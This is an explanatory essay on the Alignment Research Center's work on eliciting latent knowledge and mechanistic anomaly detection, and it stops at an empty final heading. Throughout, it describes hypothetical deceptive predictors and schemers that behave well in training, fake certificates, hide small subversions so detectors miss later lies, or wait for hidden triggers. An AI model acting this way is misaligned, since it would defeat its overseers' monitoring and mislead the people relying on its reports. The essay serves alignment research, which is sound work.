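Researchers at the Alignment Research Center were very unsure how much of the remaining problem ontology identification covered, and couldn't say whether it was 50% or 5%. They thought it plausible that learned optimization would be straightforward once they had solved ontology identification, but also plausible that learned optimization contained most of the difficulty. In a footnote, they suggested that their techniques might already be close to solving ontology identification, and that most of the remaining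 complications might be learned optimization.

Christiano began with the more ominous possibility that training produces a capable agent with its own goals, and looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without training it. These methods ran into the problem of ontology identification, because people who acquired the agent's model of the world still couldn't use it to tell whether a proposed action was dangerous. The report's starting point therefore came from work on dangerous optimizers.

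In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues explain why they expect a translation to exist between the predictor's model and the human model. They assume that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a direct translator can in effect go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human model. But a manipulative hypothesis predicts well because its inhabitants copy our observations. It corresponds to our world through their output, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to the diamond.

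A predictor like this is also hard to classify as a case of either ontology identification or learned optimization. It does ordinary inference over hypotheses, as in ontology identification, but one of the hypotheses contains optimizers. Christiano and colleagues warn that these two difficulties are more like "genres of counterexamples" than separate problems. They are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other, because important difficulties could "slip through the conceptual cracks". Their own report doesn't assume that learned optimization has been solved, but it mostly studies predictors without it, which has much the same effect.

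### Advice for practice

In a section on practical methods, Christiano and colleagues consider what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI system with very little time to prepare. They would start with their precaution of training many reporters and heeding any alarm, then vary the penalties, architectures and data sources, including a small amount of extremely carefully labelled data. They think this might work for ontology identification and other simple cases, but they expect these methods to "almost certainly break down" for sufficiently large models that implement learned optimization.

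The report doesn't describe how the breakdown would happen. A malign predictor is a problem because all the reporters read the same beliefs. Suppose the diamond has been stolen and there are fifty reporters, ten direct translators and forty human simulators. If the predictor is sound, the ten translators report the theft and the owner investigates. If the predictor believes that the diamond is safe, a reporter would have to misreport that belief to raise the alarm. All fifty say the diamond is safe, and the owner has what looks like the strongest possible reassurance.

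ARC also suggests training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor can't be sure what the human evaluators are capable of. A human simulator that relied on the predictor's knowledge of people would then know less about the evaluators. This might also make it harder for a manipulative part of the predictor to judge when it could mislead people without being caught, though ARC doesn't mention this use.

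### Manipulated people

The report's appendix on avoiding "subtle manipulation" concerns the manipulation of people. In one example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has carefully chosen, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong, so narrow elicitation wouldn't reveal the problem.

Christiano and colleagues propose comparing the advertisements the person might have watched, between which the person has no strong preference beforehand. If nearly all the future versions of the person would reject a life of making paperclips, the one who embraces it is probably the result of someone's careful selection, and the AI system shouldn't treat that version's wishes as a guide.

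In a comment on ARC's announcement, Wei Dai asked why this wouldn't also screen out a friend's good arguments. The reply was that it would screen out anything in the environment that significantly changed a person's values, unless the person had specifically wanted it.

This method relies on the AI system to predict correctly what each version of the person would come to value. Those predictions help protect the person from the marketer, who influences the person but not the predictions. The inhabitants of a manipulative hypothesis could influence the predictions themselves, for instance by making the system predict that almost every version of the person would end up loving paperclips.

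### Objections to the choice of scope

One early commenter pointed out that solving a problem under worst-case assumptions solves it in every case, whereas a method that works for Bayes nets might fail on anything else. Cotra replied that the Bayes net was only the breaker's current example, and that if a builder found a method that handled it, the breaker would propose a harder predictor.

This is a good defence of the order of work. None of the methods got past the simplest predictor, so testing them on a malign one would have done little to show which was best. It gives weaker support to Christiano and colleagues' larger claim that ELK may contain all the "real meat" of the alignment problem. The base-case argument suggests that a solution could extend to harder predictors if it were applied again to the models they contain. That might work if one of those models knows about the theft,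 but if none does, applying the method again won't reveal it, and part of the problem lies outside ELK.

In the LessWrong post *elk shaving*, a critic called ELK an incredibly narrow slice of the subject and asked how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the AI system not to deceive people at all. If the predictor is sound, a reasonable reply is that the reporter is a small addition with its own training, so people can try to make it honest without trusting the planner that chooses the actions. The objection is stronger if the predictor might be malign, because the owner then has to trust the predictor's beliefs as well, and a method that only improves the reporter gives no reason to do so.

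Other researchers preferred to work on the predictor. Cotra contrasted ELK with a Machine Intelligence Research Institute project to develop AI systems that think more like people. As she understood it, the institute was quite sceptical that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and hoped to make such problems easier to solve in practice.

In the discussion under the announcement, the exchange that came closest to corrupted beliefs was about predictors that are merely wrong. A commenter suggested that a predictor might not know that a plan involved tampering, and might mistakenly expect the plan to keep the diamond safe. ARC agreed that some predictors would make this mistake, but didn't think it was a big problem. Successful tampering depends on getting particular details right, and these differ from the details that would protect the diamond. A planner that relied on such a predictor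 could find the details needed for tampering only by luck.

This seems right for ordinary mistakes, but the argument depends on the predictor's ignorance, and a manipulated predictor may not be ignorant in the relevant sense. The agents inside a manipulative hypothesis could know which actions would corrupt the camera, and so get the details of the tampering right. They could also forecast the resulting footage accurately while making their own world contain a diamond that the vault had protected. The planner would then rate the plan highly because of its footage, and a direct translator would report that the diamond was safe.

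## ARC's ideas for predictors that contain their own optimizer

Christiano and colleagues discuss optimizers inside a predictor in a short appendix, which they present as preliminary. They propose three remedies for the ELK problems that such optimizers create. They designed none of them to deal with manipulation, but one might help against it.

Some complex predictors need no remedy. Part of the vault's predictor might use logical deduction, for example to infer from an open door and a silent alarm that someone has a key. Christiano and colleagues expect such deductions to work much like inference in a Bayes net, so a direct translator that can interpret the symbols could still report the result. The problem arises when the predictor builds a new model with symbols that no reporter has encountered.

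### A model trained for one occasion

Suppose a plan releases a swarm of small drones in the vault, and the predictor has no existing model of how the swarm will move. It could train a small model on the spot, use it to forecast the footage, and then discard it. In that model, variable 17 might record whether the drones are carrying the diamond. For the next plan, which fills the vault with smoke, the predictor trains a different model, where variable 17 means something else.

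The predictor learns a new small model for each input, so a reporter can't memorise what variable 17 means. It has to learn a new translation each time, in effect training an "inner" reporter for each small model and solving a small ELK problem for every question. This should add little compute if ELK adds little to the compute needed to train a large model, because the predictor already solves a learning problem for every input.

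If human simulators weren't a concern, ordinary training might be enough, because the outer reporter could learn to run ELK on each small model and answer from the result. If the ELK method needed human labour, the reporter would have to learn the relevant facts about people and use them in place of that labour.

But the outer reporter could also learn a shortcut, which Christiano and colleagues call the meta-human-simulator. For the drone plan, it would work roughly like this:

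1. Find the small model inside the predictor.
2. Work out how people would answer simple questions about the scene.
3. Use gradient descent to train an inner reporter that gives those answers.
4. Put the owner's question to the inner reporter and pass on its answer.

An honest outer reporter would differ at step 3, where it would use a method that reliably produces a direct translator. Both outer reporters get perfect scores on every plan that people can label, so training doesn't favor the one that does this extra work. The people outside choose ELK over plain gradient descent because they know that plain gradient descent might produce a human simulator, but the outer reporter is trained only to get good scores.

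Step 3 could also give different results for different plans. Gradient descent might find a direct translator for the drones and a human simulator for the smoke. Testing the outer reporter on drones would then reveal little about its answers on smoke.

### Three remedies for the inner learner

**Imitative generalization.** ARC also considered using imitative generalization to improve the labels, by searching for a better human net. Here the method would search for information about where the small model is and how the predictor trains it. With that information, people could apply ELK to the small model themselves, answer questions about the drones that they couldn't answer before, and train the outer reporter on those answers. The outer reporter might then learn to run ELK on small models without human help.

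The hope is that the outer reporter can learn to find the small model more easily than it can learn to train a good inner reporter for it, since the training would require finding the model anyway. But Christiano and colleagues say only that the outer reporter "could" learn the right strategy. The remedy also assumes that people already have a working ELK method.

**Asking for a certificate.** Suppose researchers had shown that the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well is a direct translator. Evidence that a reporter was the fastest would then be a reason to trust it. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of evidence a certificate. For the main predictor, the trainers would produce the certificate by searching for the fastest reporter. For the drone model, the outer reporter would run the search and submit the certificate with its answer. A meta-human-simulator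 would have no certificate to submit.

ARC considers this plausible, but sees "huge questions and uncertainties". A realistic certificate would probably combine evidence from the trainers' search and the reporter's. One difficulty is that it is easy to show a function is fast, but hard to show that no other function is faster.

One option is to do nothing extra, because some solutions might carry over to the inner reporter. Christiano and colleagues call these solutions "reflective". For example, a penalty on using values that the predictor computes late might also lead the outer reporter to train an inner reporter that avoids late values in the small model.

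ARC doesn't find this example particularly plausible, because searching for an inner reporter takes much more computation than using it once. Suppose the search takes a million steps, and the finished inner reporter takes ten steps if it reads early values and twenty if it reads late ones. The penalty would then differ by ten steps in a million, which is too little to matter. ARC thinks reflectiveness is a good sign in a proposal, but expects to find a method for ontology identification first and then discover that it is reflective.

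### A predictor that plans how to predict

In the appendix's other case, the predictor uses an inner model of the world to plan its own calculations. Christiano and colleagues imagine a scratchpad, which could be pen and paper or an external calculator. The predictor uses the inner model to estimate which sequence of steps on the scratchpad would give the best forecast of the footage, then carries it out. For the drones, this could mean choosing between a rough simulation of the whole swarm and a precise simulation of the three drones nearest the pedestal.

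The predictor's knowledge of the diamond is in the inner model, so ELK needs to work there. The planner then has to use the result when it answers questions.

Imitative generalization would avoid training the planner at all. Training would look for the inner model directly, in a form that people can use. The inner model may be simpler to describe than the whole predictor, which also includes the planning. People would need help to use the inner model as well as the planner does, so Christiano and colleagues suggest iterated amplification, in which people divide a hard question into easier ones and pass them to AI assistants trained in earlier rounds of the same process. A faster model would then learn to imitate the people and their assistants. Because gradient descent would train the inner model directly, engineers could apply ELK to it in the usual way.

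Christiano and colleagues link this to the idea of using imitative generalization on the reporter. They hope to improve their penalties until a typical bad reporter is an optimizer that uses direct translation and tricks for scoring well. People could then learn both the translation and the tricks, and discard the tricks when they wanted honest answers. Christiano and colleagues think the chance of improving the penalties this much is below 50%. Giving people the tricks in a usable form might also take more resources than building them into an agent.

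A certificate might be easier to get from a planner, because a planner works out how to score well. If the training objective rewards answers that come with good certificates, the planner might need to solve ELK for its own inner model.

Doing nothing would mean setting an ELK objective and letting the planner work out how to meet it. Christiano and colleagues are sceptical of this because a powerful planner could probably tell whether an input might have appeared in training. If it reasons about how to keep the loss low, they think it could behave pathologically on inputs that could never have appeared.

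The scratchpad can also hold knowledge of its own, since the planner might use it to train another model or even to design a new kind of AI system. There would then be two places to look for hidden knowledge, so one ELK problem would become two smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues would leave the most exotic cases to future people and AI systems, as long as those systems were motivated to solve the alignment problem for anything they built. They think imitative generalization would clearly provide that motivation, but they aren't sure the other two remedies would.

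### A planner with a different aim

The planner in the appendix aims for a low loss. A manipulator might instead aim to get the diamond stolen, and keep its loss low because developers would retrain or replace a predictor that forecast badly. The two behave the same way whenever someone checks their answers.

| Question | Planner that aims for a low loss | Manipulator that uses a low loss as a means |
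|---|---|---|
| People can check the answer | Gives the answer on the label | Gives the answer on the label |
| Nobody can check, and the manipulator has no stake in it | Gives the answer it expects would have scored well | Probably gives the same answer, to keep people's trust |
| Nobody can check, and the answer affects the theft | Gives the answer it expects would have scored well | Says the diamond is safe |

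A planner that aims for a low loss also has no reason to falsify the footage forecast, but a manipulator does if a false forecast would lead the owner to choose a plan that lets the thief in.

Suppose first that the manipulator's inner model correctly represents the theft. Imitative generalization is the most promising remedy in this case, because people would adopt the inner model without the planner or its aim. This requires people and their assistants to forecast about as well as the manipulator. Otherwise, a developer who cares mainly about forecasts will prefer the manipulator.

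It also matters that training finds the inner model directly, because a finished manipulator could give engineers an altered copy if they tried to extract the model from it.

A certificate is weaker protection because it is evidence that someone has translated a particular model correctly, but not that the planner uses that model for its forecasts. A manipulator could keep a second model in which the diamond never leaves its pedestal, honestly apply ELK to that model, and submit a valid certificate for the answer "safe". Comparing the second model's forecasts with the footage wouldn't expose the deception if the thief had left a convincing replica. The trainers would need some other way to check that the planner was using the certified model.

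Doing nothing works only if the planner actually aims to meet the ELK objective. A manipulative planner would meet it during training and stop when lying became more useful.

If nothing in the predictor represents the theft, a certificate would confirm that the reporter had correctly translated a false belief. Doing nothing would give the same false answer.

Imitative generalization could still help, because people's judgments of plausibility influence which model training selects. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, the manipulative program had 8 times the weight of the true one. If people judged the manipulative hypothesis 64 times less plausible than its program's length implied, it would have an eighth of the true hypothesis's weight. The reported chance that the diamond was there would then fall from 88% to 12%, even if nobody opened the vault to check.

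But people would have to recognise what the hypothesis was, which is hard if it is expressed as thousands of unfamiliar variables. And if the search never found the true hypothesis, judging the plausibility of the ones it did find would not produce it.

### An overseer who knows what every part knows

Christiano had been working on a broader version of this problem before ARC's report. In 2019 he proposed a property called ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has this property if it is better informed than any computation in some class, or any part of one. Such an overseer could judge a predictor without relying on the predictor to report its latent knowledge.

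Christiano first had to say what it means for a computation to believe something. He took the overseer's beliefs to be its answers to questions. This wouldn't work for a computation that might mislead people, so he allowed any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, we might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it thinks are good. Or we might say that a program knows a number is prime if it outputs 1 and would have output 0 if the number had been composite.

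An interpretation is unreasonable if the hard part of finding the answer happens in the interpretation itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it answers that question correctly.

He then defined what it means for the overseer to be better informed. Write E for the expectations of the person deciding whom to trust, E_A for the overseer's, and E_C for those ascribed to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

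E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

Suppose the vault's owner learns that the overseer gives the diamond a 10% chance of being safe, while the predictor gives it 90%. The owner's estimate should then be 10%, because the owner trusts the overseer to have already considered any good reason for the predictor's higher figure.

No single overseer can dominate every possible computation, so Christiano allowed the overseer's power to grow with that of the computation it was judging. He hoped that the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation. In practice, the overseer might also inspect the computation, for example by reading a neural network's activations.

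This property would help against a manipulator that knows the truth. Christiano gave the example of a computation that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the computation knows that the backdoor will work, a universal overseer knows it too. The protection could still fail if the computation makes an assumption that the overseer considers silly and the assumption happens to be right.

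A universal overseer might also help when no part of the predictor knows where the diamond is. If some part aims to mislead people, the overseer should know about that aim and discount the forecast. The owner would then know not to rely on the predictor's answer, though not what had happened to the diamond. A translation of the predictor's beliefs about the diamond wouldn't provide this warning.

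Christiano also considered a computation in which one reasoner designs another. The overseer would first learn everything the designer knows, including why it expects the new reasoner to work, and then use that knowledge to judge the new reasoner. This resembles applying ELK at each level. He worried more about opaque methods that work well in practice for no reason that people could understand.

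Evan Hubinger pointed out a gap in the definition. A search for ways to betray people might happen during training and leave only its results in the network's weights, like entries in a lookup table. It would be unreasonable to ascribe beliefs to such a table, so an overseer could dominate the finished network and still miss the betrayal. Hubinger concluded that the overseer has to dominate the whole training process. In the vault example, the training process may have represented the theft even if the finished predictor doesn't.

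Also in 2019, Christiano considered systems that learn a range of possible world models and then plan with them. He recognised that some of the models might be malicious and suggested two defences. A universal overseer could remove the malicious models, since it would know their goals, or it could supply a better prior than they used, so that they would predict worse than the overseer and have little influence.

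Both defences depend on the overseer. Christiano's idealised overseer was a huge tree of people, each passing parts of a question to others, and he worried that such a tree could develop malicious optimization. He proposed that a similar tree, filtered in the same way, should check each result three times. If each check failed once in 100,000 times, independently of the others, two of the three would fail about 3 times in 10 billion. But a malicious computation might find an input that made the checks fail together.

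### A prior that manipulators can't improve on

In 2020 Christiano argued for addressing the cause of the problem. He thought agents inside the universal prior's hypotheses gain influence because they can work out which hypotheses are sensible, and so have a better prior than the universal prior.

Besides the manipulation already described, Christiano worried that the simplest agents that predict well might not generalise to the questions people care about, which could put well-behaved AI systems at a disadvantage. He said it was unclear how serious either problem would be in practice, but considered both huge obstacles in theory.

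His preferred solution was to start with a better prior, so that no agent inside the system could predict better than the system itself. He acknowledged that a neural network could never use people's real prior exactly, but the prior only had to be as good as the learning process could manage. If a network learned a better prior internally, that would show the original could have been improved.

This approach could help even if no part of the finished predictor knows about the theft, because it would act before the predictor had settled on a false hypothesis. The true hypothesis would keep more of its weight, and the manipulative one would lose the advantage a poor prior gave it. But someone would have to find a better prior. Christiano's best guess for how to find one was a method called learning the prior, later known as imitative generalization. *Notes on Learning the Prior* strongly criticizes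 the method but doesn't dismiss it.

By 2021, Christiano and colleagues were using imitative generalization mainly to give people access to what an inner model knows. On combining it with penalties on the reporter, they say the "human prior ought to help" people learn useful tricks more effectively than gradient descent does. They don't discuss using that prior to keep manipulative hypotheses out of the predictor.

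## Mechanistic anomaly detection: checking why a prediction comes out as it does

The methods in ARC's 2021 report mostly try to produce an honest reporter. During 2022 ARC moved almost all its effort to a method that doesn't need one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the plan, which grew out of the earlier idea of examining the reasons for a reporter's consistency:

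1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and people are sure that it did.
2. Find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights turn these inputs into forecasts of a safe-looking diamond.
3. When a new input produces the same forecast, test whether π still accounts for it, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

The explanation has to describe the predictor's computation. Saying that the predictor forecasts diamonds because training rewarded it for matching the camera is equally true of its forecasts on the night of a theft. For a predictor that simulates physics, a useful explanation would be that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image hardly changes from one frame to the next.

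Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image is as steady as before, but now because he copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. The atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a large disturbance that the robber designed to leave everything looking the same.

ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. A strange scene could therefore pass, and a familiar-looking one could raise an alarm.

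### What ARC means by a heuristic explanation

Nobody expects to prove that a complex predictor will forecast a stable diamond, so ARC wants a weaker kind of explanation, which it discussed in the 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Presuming independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But about one in ln n numbers near a large n is prime, and if we treat the primality of n and n + 2 as independent, the expected number of pairs grows without limit. Most mathematicians find this convincing, although a new fact about primes could in principle overturn it.

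Similarly, suppose the vault has a pressure plate under the diamond and a camera, and each looks normal in 90% of the predictor's forecasts on the trusted data. If the two were independent, both would look normal in 81% of the forecasts, but both look normal in 90%. The explanation for the higher rate is that both sensors respond to whether the diamond is there.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal overview from 2026, describes a rule that such estimates should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example asks whether numbers below 2³⁰ tend to have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 520 have an even count and 480 an odd one.

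- Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, and estimates the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04.
- A mechanistic estimate presumes that the unchecked numbers balance out, and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

The rule matters for a predictor that might be malign. Under this approach, any confidence in its forecast about the theft has to come from how the predictor works, not from a long run of correct forecasts.

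ARC assumes that every surprising regularity in a computation has a structural reason, and calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and the 2026 overview acknowledges that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition.

### Three nights at the vault

A real explanation would have many parts, some of them bad. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted data. Nobody knows which are bad, but people who chose the data carefully may be confident that the bad ones add up to less than a small share ε. The complete set of good reasons must then satisfy

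Σ p_k (over the set) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The Alignment Research Center calls any set that meets this condition "plausibly good". On a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that accounts for the least of the forecast. If even one such set fails to account for it, the detector treats the forecast as anomalous.

With invented numbers, the predictor's forecasts of a safe-looking diamond on the trusted data might break down like this:

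| Mechanism | Share of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nobody comes and the diamond sits still | 90% |
| A robber comes and the steel door stops him | 9.9% |
| Someone tampers with the camera or leaves a replica | 0.06% |
| A fog machine drives the robber away | 0.04% |

Tampering has a share even if it never happened in the trusted data, because the predictor gives it some probability on an ordinary night. If ε is 0.5%, every plausibly good set must include the undisturbed diamond and the steel door, since leaving out either would lose at least 9.9%, but the set can leave out tampering and fog.

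| New situation | Least that a plausibly good set accounts for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robber attacks the door and it holds | All of the forecast | No alarm |
| A thief leaves a replica | None of it | Alarm |
| The vault fills with fog and the robber gives up | None of it | Alarm, although the diamond is safe |

ARC recognised that a clever new defence could look as suspicious as tampering. Its proposed remedy uses both sensors, the camera and the plate. An explanation must still account for nearly all of their agreement on the trusted data, so it must include the link from the diamond to both. It must also account for each sensor's reading on the new input. The detector picks the explanation that meets both requirements while accounting for the least agreement between the sensors.

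In the fog case, to account for the camera's reading, the explanation must include the fact that fog kept the diamond safe. The link from the diamond to both sensors then explains why they agree, so there is no alarm. When a thief tampers with both sensors, the explanation can include the two readings as separate facts and leave out their common cause. Their agreement remains unexplained, so the alarm sounds.

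ARC found this plausible for the simple explanations it was studying, but mostly put the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

### Doing without the reporter

ARC's plan doesn't train any part of the system to answer questions, so no part learns to imitate the labellers as a human simulator does. People only have to judge that appearances matched reality in the trusted data, and never have to label a convincing replica. The 2026 impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it covers strategies that rely only on the agent's behaviour.

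If the predictor is sound, a swap shows up in its computation, so the detector has a difference to find. The owner learns less from an alarm than from an honest reporter, because an alarm means only that the usual reason for the prediction has failed, and the owner still has to find out what happened.

The same problem could also arise within the explanation. Suppose π covers only the last step of the computation, in which the predictor draws a diamond because its internal description of the footage contains one. That remains true after a theft, so the detector doesn't flag the theft. An explanation has to trace the prediction back to the diamond itself. The two-sensor proposal tries to locate the diamond as the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet.

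In 2022 ARC thought there was a good chance that neither its own plan nor any other could find explanations. But it noted that in the cases where its search methods failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn a direct translator, even with correct labels. If so, no approach to ELK would work in those cases.

### When the manipulator's good behaviour has a motive

ARC hoped the same test would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve some aim of its own. ARC's example is a video predictor that picks whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It forecasts accurately in training to survive, then gives false forecasts after deployment to help a robot rebellion.

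The model may use the same parts of its network to forecast honestly in training and to deceive during a rebellion. But in training its forecasts vary with its beliefs about each video, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. During the rebellion they vary with its strategy. ARC hoped a detector could distinguish these two sources of variation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then applies the argument to a predictor that honestly tries to forecast the world but suspects that it is in a simulation. The predictor concludes that the simulators probably built the simulation to influence predictors like itself. Its ordinary forecasts are reasonable, but at key moments it expects the simulators to introduce errors, and it forecasts those errors. ARC considers this equivalent to deceptive alignment and says it should be an anomaly "for identical reasons". This malign predictor,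 missing from the 2021 report, appears a year later in a short passage about failures that ARC mostly considered even more speculative than deceptive alignment.

Whether a manipulated forecast would be an anomaly depends on how the manipulation works. Suppose the agents in a manipulative hypothesis normally pass on the footage that their simulation of our world produces. On the night of the theft, they instead run a separate calculation to find which false forecast would help the thief, and output that forecast. This calculation did not produce any of the trusted forecasts, so the detector flags the result. The owner then knows not to rely on the forecast, but still doesn't know where the diamond is. Engineers can shut the system down and retrain it on that input. ARC acknowledges that this might be inadequate if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can work out the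 correct answer.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, objects in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that the agents forecast accurately in the first place because accuracy gave them influence. He argues that a schemer that betrays people is acting for the same reason it did in training, which is to gain power in the long run.

The result then depends on how finely the explanation divides the predictor's behaviour. With ε at 0.5%, two explanations of the same agents would lead to opposite results:

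| Explanation of the trusted forecasts | When the agents lie about the theft |
|---|---|
| "They output whatever serves their aims" (100%) | The same mechanism accounts for the lie, so there is no alarm |
| "They pass on the true footage when lying wouldn't pay" (99.99%) and "they alter it when lying would pay" (0.01%) | The detector can leave out the second mechanism, so it raises an alarm |

Because ARC's detector searches for the worst plausibly good set, it would use the finer division if the language of explanations allowed it. But fine divisions also cause false alarms. ARC imagines a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, with ε set to one in a billion. A diamond that stays put through any one of them would look as suspicious as one that appears safe because of tampering.

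Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion in training. If unnoticed lies produced 1% of the trusted forecasts and ε were 0.5%, every plausibly good set would include lying, and a later lie would pass as normal. People have to set ε above the share of bad reasons in their data, and a competent manipulator would try to make them underestimate that share.

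The two-hypothesis vault is another hard case. The manipulative hypothesis has 89% of the weight, and its inhabitants output footage from a world where the diamond never moves, both on trusted nights and on the night of the theft. Only the true hypothesis, with 11%, predicts the safe-looking footage by modeling the theft. The detector would therefore find that about 89% of the forecast was produced in the usual way. An owner who required 95% would get a warning, but only because the predictor still gave the true hypothesis some weight. If it had discarded that hypothesis, its computation would be the same on both nights and there would be no anomaly to detect.

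### Novelty and tampering

Most of Matolcsi's doubts concern false alarms. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond, and a vault AI that shoots them down with its own swarm, so the diamond falls back into place. If nothing like this is in the trusted data, he can't see how a detector could treat it as normal and still flag tampering. His former colleagues agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected fewer of them than he did. He feared that the detector would raise an alarm whenever a robber brought a different kind of drill. He also doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

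By the time he left, ARC hoped to detect tampering by its fragility. If half of the actions are deleted from an AI's honest plan to defend the vault, the robber may get in, and both cameras will show an empty pedestal. If half are deleted from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. A predictor that could forecast the results of partial plans would reveal this difference.

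Matolcsi thinks this clever and possibly useful, but sees several obstacles:

- Nobody knows how to delete parts of an explanation, as opposed to parts of a plan. It is unclear, for instance, whether deleting "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest defence would make the forecast footage incoherent.
- A plan with 40 actions has over a trillion subsets. He expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
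- An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Half of that plan might produce no tampering at all, so the footage would stay coherent.
- The robber might attack the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the defence would leave some cameras showing a false picture, and the detector would blame the AI.

ARC had no answer to the case where the robber attacks the cameras. The hired tamperers matter more for a malign predictor, because a manipulator can choose a form of deception that still works when someone removes half of it.

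To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often studied a simpler problem called safe distillation. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U do the same task, and an anomaly is any input where U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time U takes, without running T. In Matolcsi's counterexample, T plays chess by searching every line of play to the end, and U is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but explaining why they agree seems to require matching parts of the network to parts of the exhaustive search, which he can't imagine doing.

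### Facts that need no explanation

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post of the series, Matolcsi argues that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because that is how people write, and an analysis of its weights should accept this as a brute fact. But if the analysis also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact, it will miss a manipulator whose good behaviour is strategic. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which behaviours to accept as brute facts.

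One reply in the discussion was that gradient descent already solves a similar problem, because it learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from others. The method for finding explanations would only have to make the same choices. The response to this was that gradient descent's preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. An explanation finder needs a prior that reliably leads it to put effort into exposing schemers, even though this doesn't improve the model's performance, and it was unclear where such a "non-malign prior" would come from. The search for explanations could therefore run into the same problem Christiano found in the universal prior.

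A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply in 2026. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside it. It prefers these facts to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" shouldn't qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly the same size, learned during training.

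This makes the distinction clearer, though ARC still has to separate facts about the data from facts about the model in practice. The reply concedes that the change makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

### Tests on small models

In 2022 ARC suggested testing detectors on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a model. Researchers know that the model's normal behavior and the backdoor are two different mechanisms, so they can easily check whether a detector separates them. ARC also suggested cases that arise naturally in language models. For example, a character in a story might give a wrong answer because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, or because it predicts that the character will lie.

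Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models with deliberately trained quirks that supervisors might not know about (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). The detectors used the models' internal features to flag test inputs that differed substantially from the training environment. Some separated normal and anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the techniques might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. The detectors didn't use ARC's explanations, which don't yet exist for models of this kind, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the full plan could work.

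### Estimating the chance of a betrayal in advance

ARC has a second use for explanations, low probability estimation, which estimates beforehand how often a model will do something terrible, whereas anomaly detection judges each input when it arrives. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) states the simplest version of the problem, which is to estimate the probability that M(x) = t for a model M, a particular output t and an input x drawn from a distribution D.

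Random testing is likely to miss a harmful output that is rare enough. If a developer can run 10,000 tests and the model betrays people on one input in 100,000, the tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A malign predictor that lies only about valuable diamonds poses the same problem.

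Under the presumption of independence, the probability of a rare event can be estimated by breaking it into several less rare events and multiplying their probabilities. In the post *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi supposes that a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, all three will occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If unkind prompts are often untrue as well, the real figure could be far higher, and the model's weights may contain no information about that correlation.

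He also describes an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody can yet factorise. An estimator that considers possible inputs in advance will give the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so training against its estimate would hardly affect the model's plan to misbehave when it sees them. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated method. The inhabitants of a manipulative hypothesis could choose a signal like this.

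ARC's first empirical paper tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation in language models*, ARC's 2024 summary, describes two methods. Importance sampling tests the inputs most likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation estimates the probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Matolcsi points out that activation extrapolation, the method inspired by ARC's ideas, did worse than importance sampling, and calls this a negative result for the agenda.

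### The programme in 2026

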